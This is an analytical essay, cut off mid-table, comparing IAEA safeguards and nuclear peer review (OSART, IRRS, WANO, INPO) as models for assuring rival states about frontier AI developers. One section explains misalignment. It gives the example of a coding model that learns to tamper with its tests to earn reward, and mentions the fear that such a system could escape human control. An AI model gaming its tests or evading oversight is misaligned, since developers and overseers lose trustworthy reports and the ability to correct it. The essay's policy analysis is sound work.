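# Nuclear safety peer review and nuclear safeguards as models for international AI safety assurance

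## Nuclear safety, security and safeguards, and the question for AI

Two kinds of international oversight apply to civil nuclear energy. Most states have promised by treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check that they do not use their nuclear material for weapons. Each state is responsible for the safety of its own reactors, and foreign experts review a plant mostly when the state or the plant's operator invites them. The contrast now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because states competing to build powerful AI may want assurance that their rivals are being careful. Assurance here means evidence strong enough to justify relying on another party's conduct.

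The operator of a nuclear plant, a company or government body, is closest to the hazard and is responsible for the plant's safety. A national regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States, licenses the operator, inspects its plants and enforces the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body based in Vienna, issues safety standards and runs safety reviews. It also applies safeguards, which are measures for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA does not license reactors and cannot order one to shut down.

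### One pond, three dangers

Spent fuel rods come out of a reactor hot and intensely radioactive, so operators keep them for years in a deep pond, where the water cools them and blocks the radiation. The rods also contain plutonium, which forms while the reactor runs and which a chemical plant can separate out for use in bombs. The pond may leak, a thief may steal the fuel, or the state that owns it may remove it to make weapons. These problems fall under safety, security and safeguards respectively, and different people deal with each.

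| | The pond leaks | Someone robs it | The state empties it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the field | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security | Safeguards |
| Who threatens whom | The plant endangers its workers and neighbours, though nobody means harm | Thieves or saboteurs, perhaps on the plant's own staff, endanger the public | The state endangers other states |
| Who is responsible | The operator, under a national regulator | The state, which gives the operator part of the job | The state must declare and account for its material |
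| What the IAEA may do | Issue standards; send reviewers on request | Issue guidance; advise and review on request | Inspect under a binding agreement and report breaches |

In its glossary of safety and security terms, the IAEA defines nuclear safety as keeping operating conditions proper, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, so that radiation does no undue harm to people or the environment. This work is usually local, done by the operator and its national regulator. On 1 September 2005 Entergy, which ran the Indian Point plant in New York State, reported seepage from a small crack in the concrete wall of a spent-fuel pool, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Indian Point Groundwater Leakage*. Less than three weeks later the NRC opened a special inspection of how the company was handling the leak. The inspection report, *Indian Point Nuclear Generating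 Unit 2*, covers the leak and contaminated groundwater later found in a monitoring well on the site. There was no need to ask whether Entergy had wanted the leak, because an operator gains nothing from an accident itself. It may still skimp on maintenance or play down a fault, which is one reason to have regulators.

Nuclear security covers theft, sabotage and other deliberate, unauthorised acts. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that removing a whole fuel assembly (a bundle of rods) from a spent fuel pond would be extremely difficult in almost any terrorist attack. An employee who knew the plant might manage to take single rods, but would get little material, and better material is easier to steal or buy elsewhere. The academies still recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission review its rules against theft by insiders. Anita Nilsson, a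 former head of the IAEA's nuclear security office, calls security "a solely national responsibility" in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework* (2025). The IAEA supports states with guidance, services, training and peer reviews. In a peer review, experts from similar organisations examine an operator or a regulator and recommend changes, but they cannot order any.

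The IAEA concedes that the line between safety and security is blurry. Security concerns what people do on purpose, while safety concerns harm from radiation whatever the cause. One measure can serve both, or help one while hindering the other. For example, a locked door that stops a thief may also slow down a fire crew. Experts also reason about the two differently. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a pump will fail, but they can rarely quantify the chance of an attack, because an attack depends on somebody's decision.

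A state is the protector when nuclear material leaks or is stolen, but it is the suspect when it removes material from its own storage pond, so other states need someone else to do the checking. For states whose agreements cover all their peaceful nuclear material, the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Under that last phrase, inspectors do not have to find a bomb, or even a bomb programme, if material is missing and the state will not account for it.

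A pond at Yongbyon in North Korea held some 8,000 spent fuel rods in steel canisters that the United States had supplied, and IAEA inspectors had fitted the building with seals and surveillance devices. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and dismissed the inspectors. The IAEA (2002) protested that it needed this equipment to confirm that North Korea had not diverted the material in the rods. A seal of this kind can show that someone has opened a canister, but it cannot stop a government from opening one.

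Thirteen months later North Korea let a small group of Americans look at the pond. One of them, the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, told the US Senate that canisters were missing or standing open (*Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, 2004). He chose one of the closed canisters at random, and it held none of its 20 rods. The North Koreans said that they had separated the plutonium, which by an outside estimate could have come to 25 to 30 kg of metal. They also said that about half of the canisters had leaked in storage, so the pond had a safety problem as well as a safeguards problem.

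The IAEA has stronger powers over safeguards than over safety, mainly because of agreements other than its founding statute. The statute lets the IAEA apply both its safeguards and its safety standards to projects that it assists, and to a state's other nuclear activities if the state asks. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the usual kind for states without nuclear weapons, a state undertakes to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the IAEA has both the right and the obligation to apply them. No agreement gives it a similar right to inspect reactors for safety. Monica Washington found in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997) that the IAEA could impose safety standards only on its own operations and on projects that it assists, and that its safety missions generally took place only by invitation.

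A binding agreement did not stop North Korea from breaking the seals. The IAEA could report this, if need be to the UN Security Council, but had no force of its own to put the rods back. And the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) do not have to accept safeguards under that treaty. Each has volunteered a list of civil material or facilities, and the IAEA chooses some of them to safeguard. The United States and China are also home to most of the leading AI developers, so the two governments with most reason to want assurance about each other's AI are exempt from the strict version of the nuclear arrangement.

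### Frontier developers and misalignment

A frontier developer is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known in the West, and Alibaba and Moonshot are among their Chinese competitors. A model is a trained system consisting of a huge collection of numbers (its weights), which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly until the system does well at its training tasks. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and it may differ from what the developer intended.

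An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend. For example, a developer might train a model to write software by rewarding it whenever a program passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests, since that earns the reward too. This is a nuisance in a simple coding assistant, but the same tendency could do serious damage in a system that works unsupervised for days with access to networks or to the developer's own computers. Many researchers fear that a capable enough misaligned system could escape human control.

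Two of the pond's dangers have fairly obvious AI counterparts: a spy can steal a model's weights, and a government can turn a civilian model into a weapon. Misalignment is harder to classify. The developer does not want it, just as Entergy did not want a leak. But a developer in a race may knowingly take more risk than people in other countries would accept, and those people could be harmed too.

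### Testing a model and auditing its developer

An outsider can study the model or the organisation to judge whether a developer has this problem under control. A model evaluation directly tests the model's abilities or behaviour. Testers might tell the model to break into a practice computer network, or give it a task where cheating would help it succeed and nobody seems to be watching, and then record what it does. The results apply only to the version tested, under the conditions of the test.

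A management audit is an outside examination of the people, rules, decisions and records the developer uses to find and control its hazards. The auditor would want to know who can stop a release, and whether that person has ever done so. Much of the work would be reading incident reports and talking to engineers without their managers present. A good auditor might follow one worrying test result through the company to find out whether anybody acted on it.

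A safety case brings together evaluation and audit. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nuclear industry also uses safety cases, and the IAEA says they will normally include a statement of how much confidence their findings deserve. For an AI model, evaluations would supply much of the evidence. Even without examining the model, an auditor can ask who checked the argument and how objections to it were handled.

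Audits of a company's safety practices and evaluations of its models cannot replace each other. A sloppy company's current model may be harmless, and a conscientious company may build a dangerous one because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger. The conscientious company would probably still do well in an audit. Audits appeal to rivals mainly because they can be done without access to the model, which helps protect secrets. Thorough evaluators need to use a model at length, often with its protective filters switched off, and what they learn about its abilities may be exactly what the developer's government wants to hide. Audits still reveal some secrets, since incident reports and meeting minutes contain a good deal of information about what a company is building.

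### What outside review is for

Outside review has at least three purposes: improving an organisation's practice, informing the public, and giving a rival state grounds to trust what it is told. A review that serves one purpose well may be nearly useless for another.

Improvement depends on staff volunteering what went wrong, and most people do that more readily when the report will stay private. A review that informs the public cannot stay private, and an organisation that expects publication has a motive to tidy up before the visit and argue over the wording afterwards. A rival state is harder to satisfy than the organisation or the public. It has to allow for the possibility that the other side is lying, so it will care less about whether the report is favourable than about whether the review would have exposed anything hidden. Friendly experts who see only what their hosts choose to show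 them may help the plant a lot and still tell the rival almost nothing. Even safeguards, with their inspection rights, do not provide certainty. The IAEA says that absolute assurance is impossible and that it aims for credible assurance.

The American visit to Yongbyon is a small example of what an invitation can achieve between adversaries. Both sides stressed that it was not an inspection. Hecker thought the North Koreans wanted independent confirmation of their claims because they suspected that Washington did not believe them. They got that confirmation at the pond, largely because they let the visitor choose which canister to open. At the plutonium separation plant, the visitors saw an industrial-scale facility in good repair and heard competent answers to their technical questions. But the tour left out the rooms for the final plutonium work, and Hecker could not confirm or deny that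 the plant had run in the first half of 2003.

The hosts at Yongbyon also had an easier task, because they were trying to prove that they had done something. An AI developer that wanted to reassure a rival would have to show that some things did not exist, such as a suppressed incident report or a second project that the auditors were never told about. It is much harder to prove an absence by letting a visitor choose a canister to inspect.

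Suppose the United States and China each agreed to let outsiders audit the safety management of their frontier developers, but not the models themselves. Nuclear reactors already have a similar arrangement, called peer review, in which visiting experts study how people run a plant and recommend changes but cannot order any. Peer review requires much less of a state than safeguards do, which is a large part of its appeal. It also deals with accidents that the host already wants to avoid, and its main purpose is to improve practice. Could audits of rival developers' safety management work the same way and still give each side good grounds to rely on the other?

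## Safeguards: how inspectors check that nuclear material is not diverted

Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares how much nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors count and measure enough of it to judge whether the declaration is true. They also look for material the state left out, which is harder. The template for comprehensive safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153.

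Under the template, inspectors aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, and to use the risk of early detection to deter states from diverting it. The template has no figures for the quantity or the detection time, so the IAEA set its own.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | Within one month |
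| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Within one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Within three months |
| Fresh low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Within one year |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that bomb-makers need. It makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment plants raise that share. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched when the share is 20 per cent or more.

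A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a state with more skill than the Americans had in 1945 could probably build a bomb with less than 8 kg. The time limits reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. That could take weeks for separated plutonium, but longer for plutonium still in spent fuel.

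### Balancing the books

The state first sends the IAEA a list of all the nuclear material its agreement covers. The list is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state also describes the design of each plant, including where the material will flow and where the operator will measure it. Inspectors may visit to check that the plant matches the description.

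The state and the IAEA then divide the plants into material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operator records each movement, and the state reports the changes every month. From time to time the operator also measures everything actually present. Anybody can then work out the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the amount present at the beginning of the period, X is the amount that came in, Y is the amount that went out, and PE is the amount present at the end. If nobody has taken any material and every measurement is perfect, the answer is zero.

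This is fairly easy in a storage pond, where inspectors can count separate pieces of fuel. It is much harder in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. The plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid and leaves as a powder, and some of it sticks to the equipment, so every figure in the formula is an estimate.

Suppose a large reprocessing plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, sends out 7,860 kg in products and waste, and ends with 600 kg. The formula gives 500 + 8,000 − 7,860 − 600 = 40 kg unaccounted for, which is five significant quantities. But a 1 per cent error in measuring the 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the missing 40 kg may be due to measurement error alone.

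If the 80 kg is treated as one standard deviation and inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they would raise the alarm only when the accounts showed more than about 132 kg missing. A state that took 8 kg would increase the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. It would have to take some 263 kg, enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure, before the chance reached 95 per cent.

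Checking the accounts every month makes a sudden diversion easier to detect, because a 1 per cent measurement error on a month's intake is less than 7 kg. However, an operator could take 6 kg a month and have 72 kg by the end of the year. And if an instrument always errs in the same direction, its monthly errors add up to the same 80 kg over the year.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Because accounting has these limits, inspectors also use seals and cameras. If a camera has filmed the only door of a plutonium store and the seals inside are intact, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements instead of weighing everything again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If a camera fails or somebody breaks a seal, inspectors may have to measure the material again.

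On a routine visit, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports and take their own measurements. They may watch the operator take samples, ask for duplicates and check that the plant's instruments are calibrated. They usually give a week's notice, or 24 hours' notice for non-reactor plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent. They may also make some visits unannounced and at random.

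The governments that negotiated the template also included protections for the inspected state. The state can object to a particular inspector and send its own officials to accompany inspectors. Inspectors may not operate the equipment. If design documents are especially sensitive, the state can make inspectors read them on its premises instead of handing over copies. It can also ask for a special balance area around a process step that involves trade secrets, so that inspectors can account for the material without studying the process. Routine inspections of a reactor may take at most 50 inspector-days a year.

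The most important restriction is on where inspectors may go. In a routine inspection, they have access only to the records and to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed on in advance.

### Material that nobody declared

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been secretly working to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings on the same site. The routine inspectors had found the declared fuel in order but had no right to enter those other buildings.

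The IAEA did have a remedy on paper. If it considers a state's information inadequate, it may seek a special inspection, which can go beyond the usual places or number of visits. But it must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, which can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay.

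The IAEA has rarely used its power to request special inspections. In 1993 it asked to inspect two sites at Yongbyon where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste that could have revealed how much plutonium the country had really made. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states can choose to accept. A state with a protocol must declare much more, including its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site and the factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit these places too, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They may wipe surfaces to collect dust, since a few particles can reveal that somebody enriched uranium there. The state may cover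 equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect its secrets, provided the inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer.

The IAEA also began to judge each state as a whole. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace this shift from safeguards before 1991 to today's "State-level concept". Analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade records and other information. For example, if a state imports special steel for enrichment machines but has declared no enrichment plant, analysts will want to know why.

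The strength of the IAEA's conclusion about a country depends on how much it has been able to see. According to the website Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA concluded for 2021 that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. For another 60 countries, it was still assessing whether there was undeclared material. For 45 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use. A rival country that reads only "no diversion found" could easily miss these differences.

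### From an unanswered question to the Security Council

If inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the IAEA's director general reports it to the Board. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can act once it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", without having to prove that any material is missing. The burden is therefore on the state to let inspectors establish the facts. This rule is sensible because a state that has hidden something is usually the only one with the evidence.

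The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it before it can report the state to the Security Council. The state cannot challenge a decision to report it through arbitration. The procedure is legal and technical until it reaches the Council, where it becomes political. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

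Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. It signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It had been applying the protocol voluntarily, but stopped in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed for years to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

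After the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, it could still estimate how much nuclear material Iran had when the attacks began. The total included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to the director general's report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this uranium. At 60 per cent enrichment, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

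In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in September, and inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites by mid-November, according to the director general's statement to the Board (IAEA 2025). Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more.

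The IAEA kept monitoring by satellite. Even before the second round of attacks, it had seen regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to enter the complex. Iran maintained that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The June 2025 finding had made this step mandatory, but the Board delayed it for more than a year to give Iran another chance, as France, Germany, Britain and the United States said in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

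After the previous referral, in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed repeated sanctions when it did not. Those sanctions lapsed under a 2015 nuclear deal and returned in 2025. New measures are unlikely this time, because Russia and China can veto them and both have denied that the referral has a legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

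In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential document described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). That month the director general told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The goal is to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, but inspectors had by then been unable to check Iran's stock for about 17 months.

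Iran told the same meeting that its attackers wanted inspections to gather intelligence for another attack, and that they would never have bombed safeguarded sites if they valued safeguards. The first point has some force, because a report on what survived in a tunnel would help anyone planning to bomb it again, whatever the IAEA's rules on confidentiality. But the argument is weaker for the 13 facilities that, by the IAEA's count, the June 2025 attacks did not touch. In the months before the agency's June 2026 report, inspectors had got into only the Bushehr site.

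Iran is an imperfect test of binding inspection rights, because two of the states that most wanted inspections were also bombing the country. It still gives a fair idea of what those rights are worth. They did not get inspectors into the tunnels, and the Security Council has not forced Iran to open them. But years of inspection had produced a credible figure for the amount of uranium at stake, and Iran's refusal to let anyone check it was a breach that the Board could report. A rival state therefore gets a warning, but it cannot be sure that the uranium is still where it should be.

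### What a distrustful state relies on

When safeguards reassure a suspicious government, they do so mainly because of five features. The first is a countable object. Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and quantities of either can be compared across countries. The second is a right of access. Without it, Iran could have turned inspectors away and broken no promise. The third is independent measurement, because inspectors would otherwise be checking the operator's figures against the operator's own instruments.

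The fourth feature is that a state can be found in breach simply for leaving inspectors unable to verify its declaration. The last is a route to consequences, which is the weakest of the five because it runs through the UN Security Council, where one friendly permanent member can veto action. A suspicious government can tolerate some weakness in enforcement if it is warned early enough to respond on its own. An arrangement without the other four features is much less useful to it, because it may get no warning at all.

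## Peer review of nuclear plants by the IAEA, WANO and INPO

Reviews of reactor safety lack most of these features because their founders wanted plant managers to hear about their weaknesses from outsiders who had done the same job elsewhere. Three organisations run most of the reviews. The IAEA sends an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) to a plant at the state's request. Operators review one another's plants through their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates plants for the industry.

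### Preparing for a mission

In early 2023, an IAEA team reviewed the only nuclear power plant in the Netherlands, at Borssele on the Schelde estuary. The plant has a single reactor, dating from 1973, and about 400 people work there. The review was the 216th mission since the IAEA's review programme began in 1982.

An operator must request a mission 18 to 24 months ahead, through its national regulator or another government body, according to the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022). The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, requested the Borssele mission, according to its *IAEA report OSART review Borssele nuclear power plant 2023* (2023). The host country normally pays. The plant, its owner or the regulator must formally agree to finance the review, though the IAEA has a fund for eligible countries, according to the IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission*.

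The IAEA's team leader and deputy visit the plant for three days, 12 to 18 months before the review mission. They agree on which areas to review and teach the staff the reviewers' methods, with practical exercises around the plant. The plant can also send someone to observe a mission elsewhere. The staff therefore know in advance what the reviewers will look at and how. This makes sense if the aim is to get staff looking for their own problems, though it would defeat an inspection intended to catch staff unprepared.

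The plant then assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. If it finds a gap, it can declare a "self-identified issue" and explain the causes and its plan for dealing with them. The reviewers receive a package of information about the plant at least a month before they arrive. They check whether the self-identified issue is real and the plan reasonable, and give the plant credit for it in the report.

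The team leader recruits up to 16 outside reviewers. Each should have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, including five as a supervisor or manager in the area under review. Nobody from the host country may join the team. The 12 reviewers at Borssele came from ten countries, according to the IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2025). Eleven worked for companies that run nuclear plants and one for Japan's nuclear regulator. Two observers came from plants in Belgium and Mexico.

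### Two and a half weeks on site

The team worked at Borssele from 23 January to 9 February. A mission normally opens with a meeting and a tour of the plant. Each reviewer then works with a counterpart, the plant employee responsible for the same area. Reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people work. The IAEA gives priority to watching, because staff may not follow a procedure that looks fine on paper.

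At four each afternoon the reviewer goes over the day's facts with the counterpart and tries to agree on them. The reviewer then writes up notes, and at five the whole team meets for an hour to compare concerns. A member of the plant's staff can sit in on this meeting and clear up misunderstandings.

Reviewers turn these notes into a finding by grouping similar facts, describing the underlying problem in one sentence and explaining how it could affect safety. They then propose what the plant should achieve, but not how. The proposal is called a recommendation if the plant falls short of the IAEA's safety standards, and a suggestion if the plant could merely do something better.

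The Borssele team made three recommendations and eight suggestions. One recommendation was to tighten controls to stop staff using unauthorised operating documents. One suggestion was that leaders should involve workers more in improving the plant. Of the 258 actions in the plant's improvement programme, 250 belonged to managers, team leaders or people in charge of a process. The reviewers also saw workers without gloves or eye protection, and some who removed possibly contaminated clothing incorrectly. Staff did not always close the fire doors.

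An experienced plant manager can infer a good deal from these minor details about how seriously people take the rules when nothing is going wrong, even though a lapse such as an open fire door does no harm on most days.

The method depends heavily on the host's good faith. Reviewers arrange interviews through their counterparts, who discuss beforehand whether a manager needs to give permission or attend. The IAEA wants open discussions rather than interrogations, and advises reviewers not to "provoke or criticise the senior management". The checklist for a finding includes whether the counterpart agrees with the facts. These rules probably encourage staff to talk, and managers are more likely to act on a problem they have already acknowledged. But the rules would be poorly suited to reviewing a plant that had falsified its records and coached its staff.

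### Who reads the report, and who can stop the reactor

On the last morning, the reviewers present their findings to the plant's managers and the regulator. They also give the plant their detailed notes, which stay confidential. The team leader then drafts the report, the plant and the regulator comment on it, and the IAEA sends the final version to the government.

The IAEA initially restricts a mission report to its own staff and the host state's authorities and plant operator. It lifts the restriction after 90 days unless the state objects. The Dutch regulator published the Borssele report in July 2023. Immediately after a mission, the IAEA publishes the good practices the team found, so if a state keeps the report private, the public may learn only what the plant does well.

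The IAEA cannot make the plant act on the report. In the foreword to the 2023 version of the IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission*, the director general calls following its advice "entirely discretionary". The national regulator still decides whether the operator may keep running the reactor. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA assesses operational safety at Dutch reactor*, the Dutch regulator said it would monitor the operator's response and compare the report with its own findings. If the IAEA team had found something alarming, it would have had to persuade the operator or the Dutch authorities to shut the reactor down.

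A smaller team usually returns after 12 to 18 months to see what the plant has done. The team returned to Borssele after 27 months, in May 2025, when two IAEA staff and two experts from Slovakia and Sweden spent five days there, according to the IAEA (2025). They judged that the plant had resolved eight of the 11 issues and made satisfactory progress on the other three.

"Satisfactory progress" is a fairly generous grade, because a plant can receive it without having solved the problem, provided it has analysed the causes and taken steps that make a solution likely. One of the three issues at Borssele concerned ageing and obsolete equipment, and equipment problems had led to several shutdowns. Another concerned radiation protection, and contamination had twice turned up outside the controlled area. The IAEA reported these failures openly, and they are the most useful part of its findings,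 but the grades alone don't show them.

The IAEA does little when a plant ignores its advice. If there are ten or more issues and progress on more than half of them is insufficient, the agency recommends that the state invite another follow-up mission in a year.

### Help without a verdict

The IAEA designed these missions to help plants improve, not to verify compliance with safety rules. Each review starts from the expectation that the plant already meets its own country's requirements. The IAEA warns that a mission does not judge the plant's overall safety or rank it against other plants, and that the findings describe the plant at only one point in time.

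This is in some tension with the IAEA's promise of an objective assessment against its standards, in which a recommendation means that the team found a shortfall. But the team never combines its findings into a pass or a fail, and the general praise in the press releases is a poor substitute for a verdict. In 2025 the agency announced that it had found a commitment to operational safety at Borssele, and it announced much the same about the Novovoronezh plant in Russia (IAEA, 2025).

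Governments can more easily accept reviews that require so little. Russia requested the Novovoronezh mission, which took place in January 2025, almost three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China requested a 17-day review of its San'ao plant before the plant began commercial operation, according to the IAEA.

### Reviewing the regulator

The IAEA has a separate peer review for national regulators, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). A neighbouring country may worry more about the regulator than about any single plant, since the regulator decides whether a reactor is safe enough to run. An IRRS team compares a country's laws, regulations and regulatory bodies with the agency's standards, including those for a regulator's authority, independence and competence. The review also covers radiation sources outside nuclear plants, so countries without reactors can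 use it.

IAEA staff lead an OSART mission, but a senior regulator from another country leads an IRRS mission. An IRRS team typically has 12 to 21 experts and stays for 9 to 15 days, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines*. Beforehand, the country answers a long set of questions about its regulatory system and drafts a plan for fixing the weaknesses it finds. This preparation may take nine months or more. The IAEA can postpone the mission if the answers are too poor to review.

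The team visits nuclear sites to watch the inspectors, not to assess the plant. A reviewer might follow an inspector on a routine visit and then ask the plant's manager about relations with the regulator. The IAEA prefers the regulator to be absent from that conversation so that the manager can speak frankly.

An IRRS mission comes somewhat closer to checking compliance than an OSART mission. The team must make a recommendation whenever it finds that the country does not meet an IAEA safety requirement, and it may address the recommendation to the government itself. The host can correct factual errors in the draft report but cannot rewrite the recommendations. Even so, the mission takes place only if the state requests it, and the state decides what to do about the advice and can keep the report restricted.

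The IAEA suggests a full review every ten years, with a follow-up two to four years after each one. The EU's nuclear safety directive requires member countries to have a peer review every ten years. Officials in charge of the IRRS told NucNet that it had become these countries' "preferred choice" for meeting the requirement (*The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*). Lithuania hosted a mission from 18 to 29 May 2026, and its regulator, VATESI, has since released the results in *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*.

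### WANO and the operators' own reviews

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The accident damaged public confidence in Western plants too, although Western operators had little contact with Soviet ones. Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded WANO in Moscow in May 1989. Its members are the organisations that run nuclear plants, so it can review a plant without a government request.

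WANO has a head office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and is developing a fifth centre in Shanghai. Some operators have moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris one because of the war in Ukraine.

Since the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO has moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. A team from outside the operator's organisation compares the plant with WANO's standards of excellence and reports on its strengths and weaknesses. WANO gives the report to the operator and does not publish it. This encourages candour, but outsiders cannot tell whether the review found anything serious.

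A plant's problems may also start at company headquarters, for example when executives cut the maintenance budget. WANO therefore conducts corporate reviews of how decisions at headquarters affect nuclear safety across the company. The IAEA also offers a corporate version of OSART. These reviews are probably the closest nuclear equivalent to a management audit of an AI developer, because they examine how a company makes decisions rather than the condition of its machines.

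Both organisations also review new plants before they start up. According to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), plant managers have had little help preparing for these visits. The existing guidance was for the reviewers, and nobody had systematically collected the lessons from plants that had already been reviewed.

A plant can deteriorate considerably in the four years between reviews. WANO now also reviews its members' reactor performance data every quarter (Dalton, 2026, *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*). It uses about 60 indicators, including whether the maintenance backlog is growing. AI tools search WANO's 35 years of peer reviews for patterns that help predict which plants are getting worse. By the end of 2025, the system covered more than 400 reactors.

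This should help WANO notice a slow decline at a plant that reports honestly, and send help sooner. WANO gets the data from its members, so this gives weaker protection against a plant that reports false figures, and reviewers still have to visit plants to check.

### INPO and the chief executives

INPO is ten years older than WANO. The US nuclear industry founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. It now has 300 staff in Atlanta and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to an INPO executive interviewed in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

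The electricity companies that run the plants fund INPO, and their chief executives make up its board. Place, the executive, called INPO a "self-regulator" that holds companies to higher standards than the law requires. When INPO's evaluators find a large enough gap at a plant, they record an "area for improvement" and its causes, and INPO works with the plant to make sure it takes the right action.

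INPO evaluators have traditionally visited each plant about every two years and given it an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. The rating lets a chief executive with no engineering training quickly see that a plant is in trouble.

INPO also makes sure that chief executives hear the results. They meet several times a year and must attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive whose plant has done badly has to face colleagues who know it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he was always clear about what was going on at the company's two Cook reactors, but less so about two of the company's coal-fired units.

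Between visits, INPO monitors the plants' data and puts each plant in one of four categories, depending on how much attention it needs. In January 2026, just under 70 per cent were in the category needing the least attention, and INPO wants to raise that share to 90 per cent by 2030. Managers can compare their plant's figures with those of the rest of the industry.

The US regulator, the NRC, formally relies on INPO in one area, the training of plant staff. A board that INPO organises decides every six years whether to renew the accreditation of a company's training programmes. Five members hear each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC checks every year that the process satisfies its training rule. Gallier quotes Place as saying that the NRC also gains confidence from knowing that INPO is working on a problem.

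### The three reviews compared

| | IAEA plant review (OSART) | WANO peer review | INPO evaluation |
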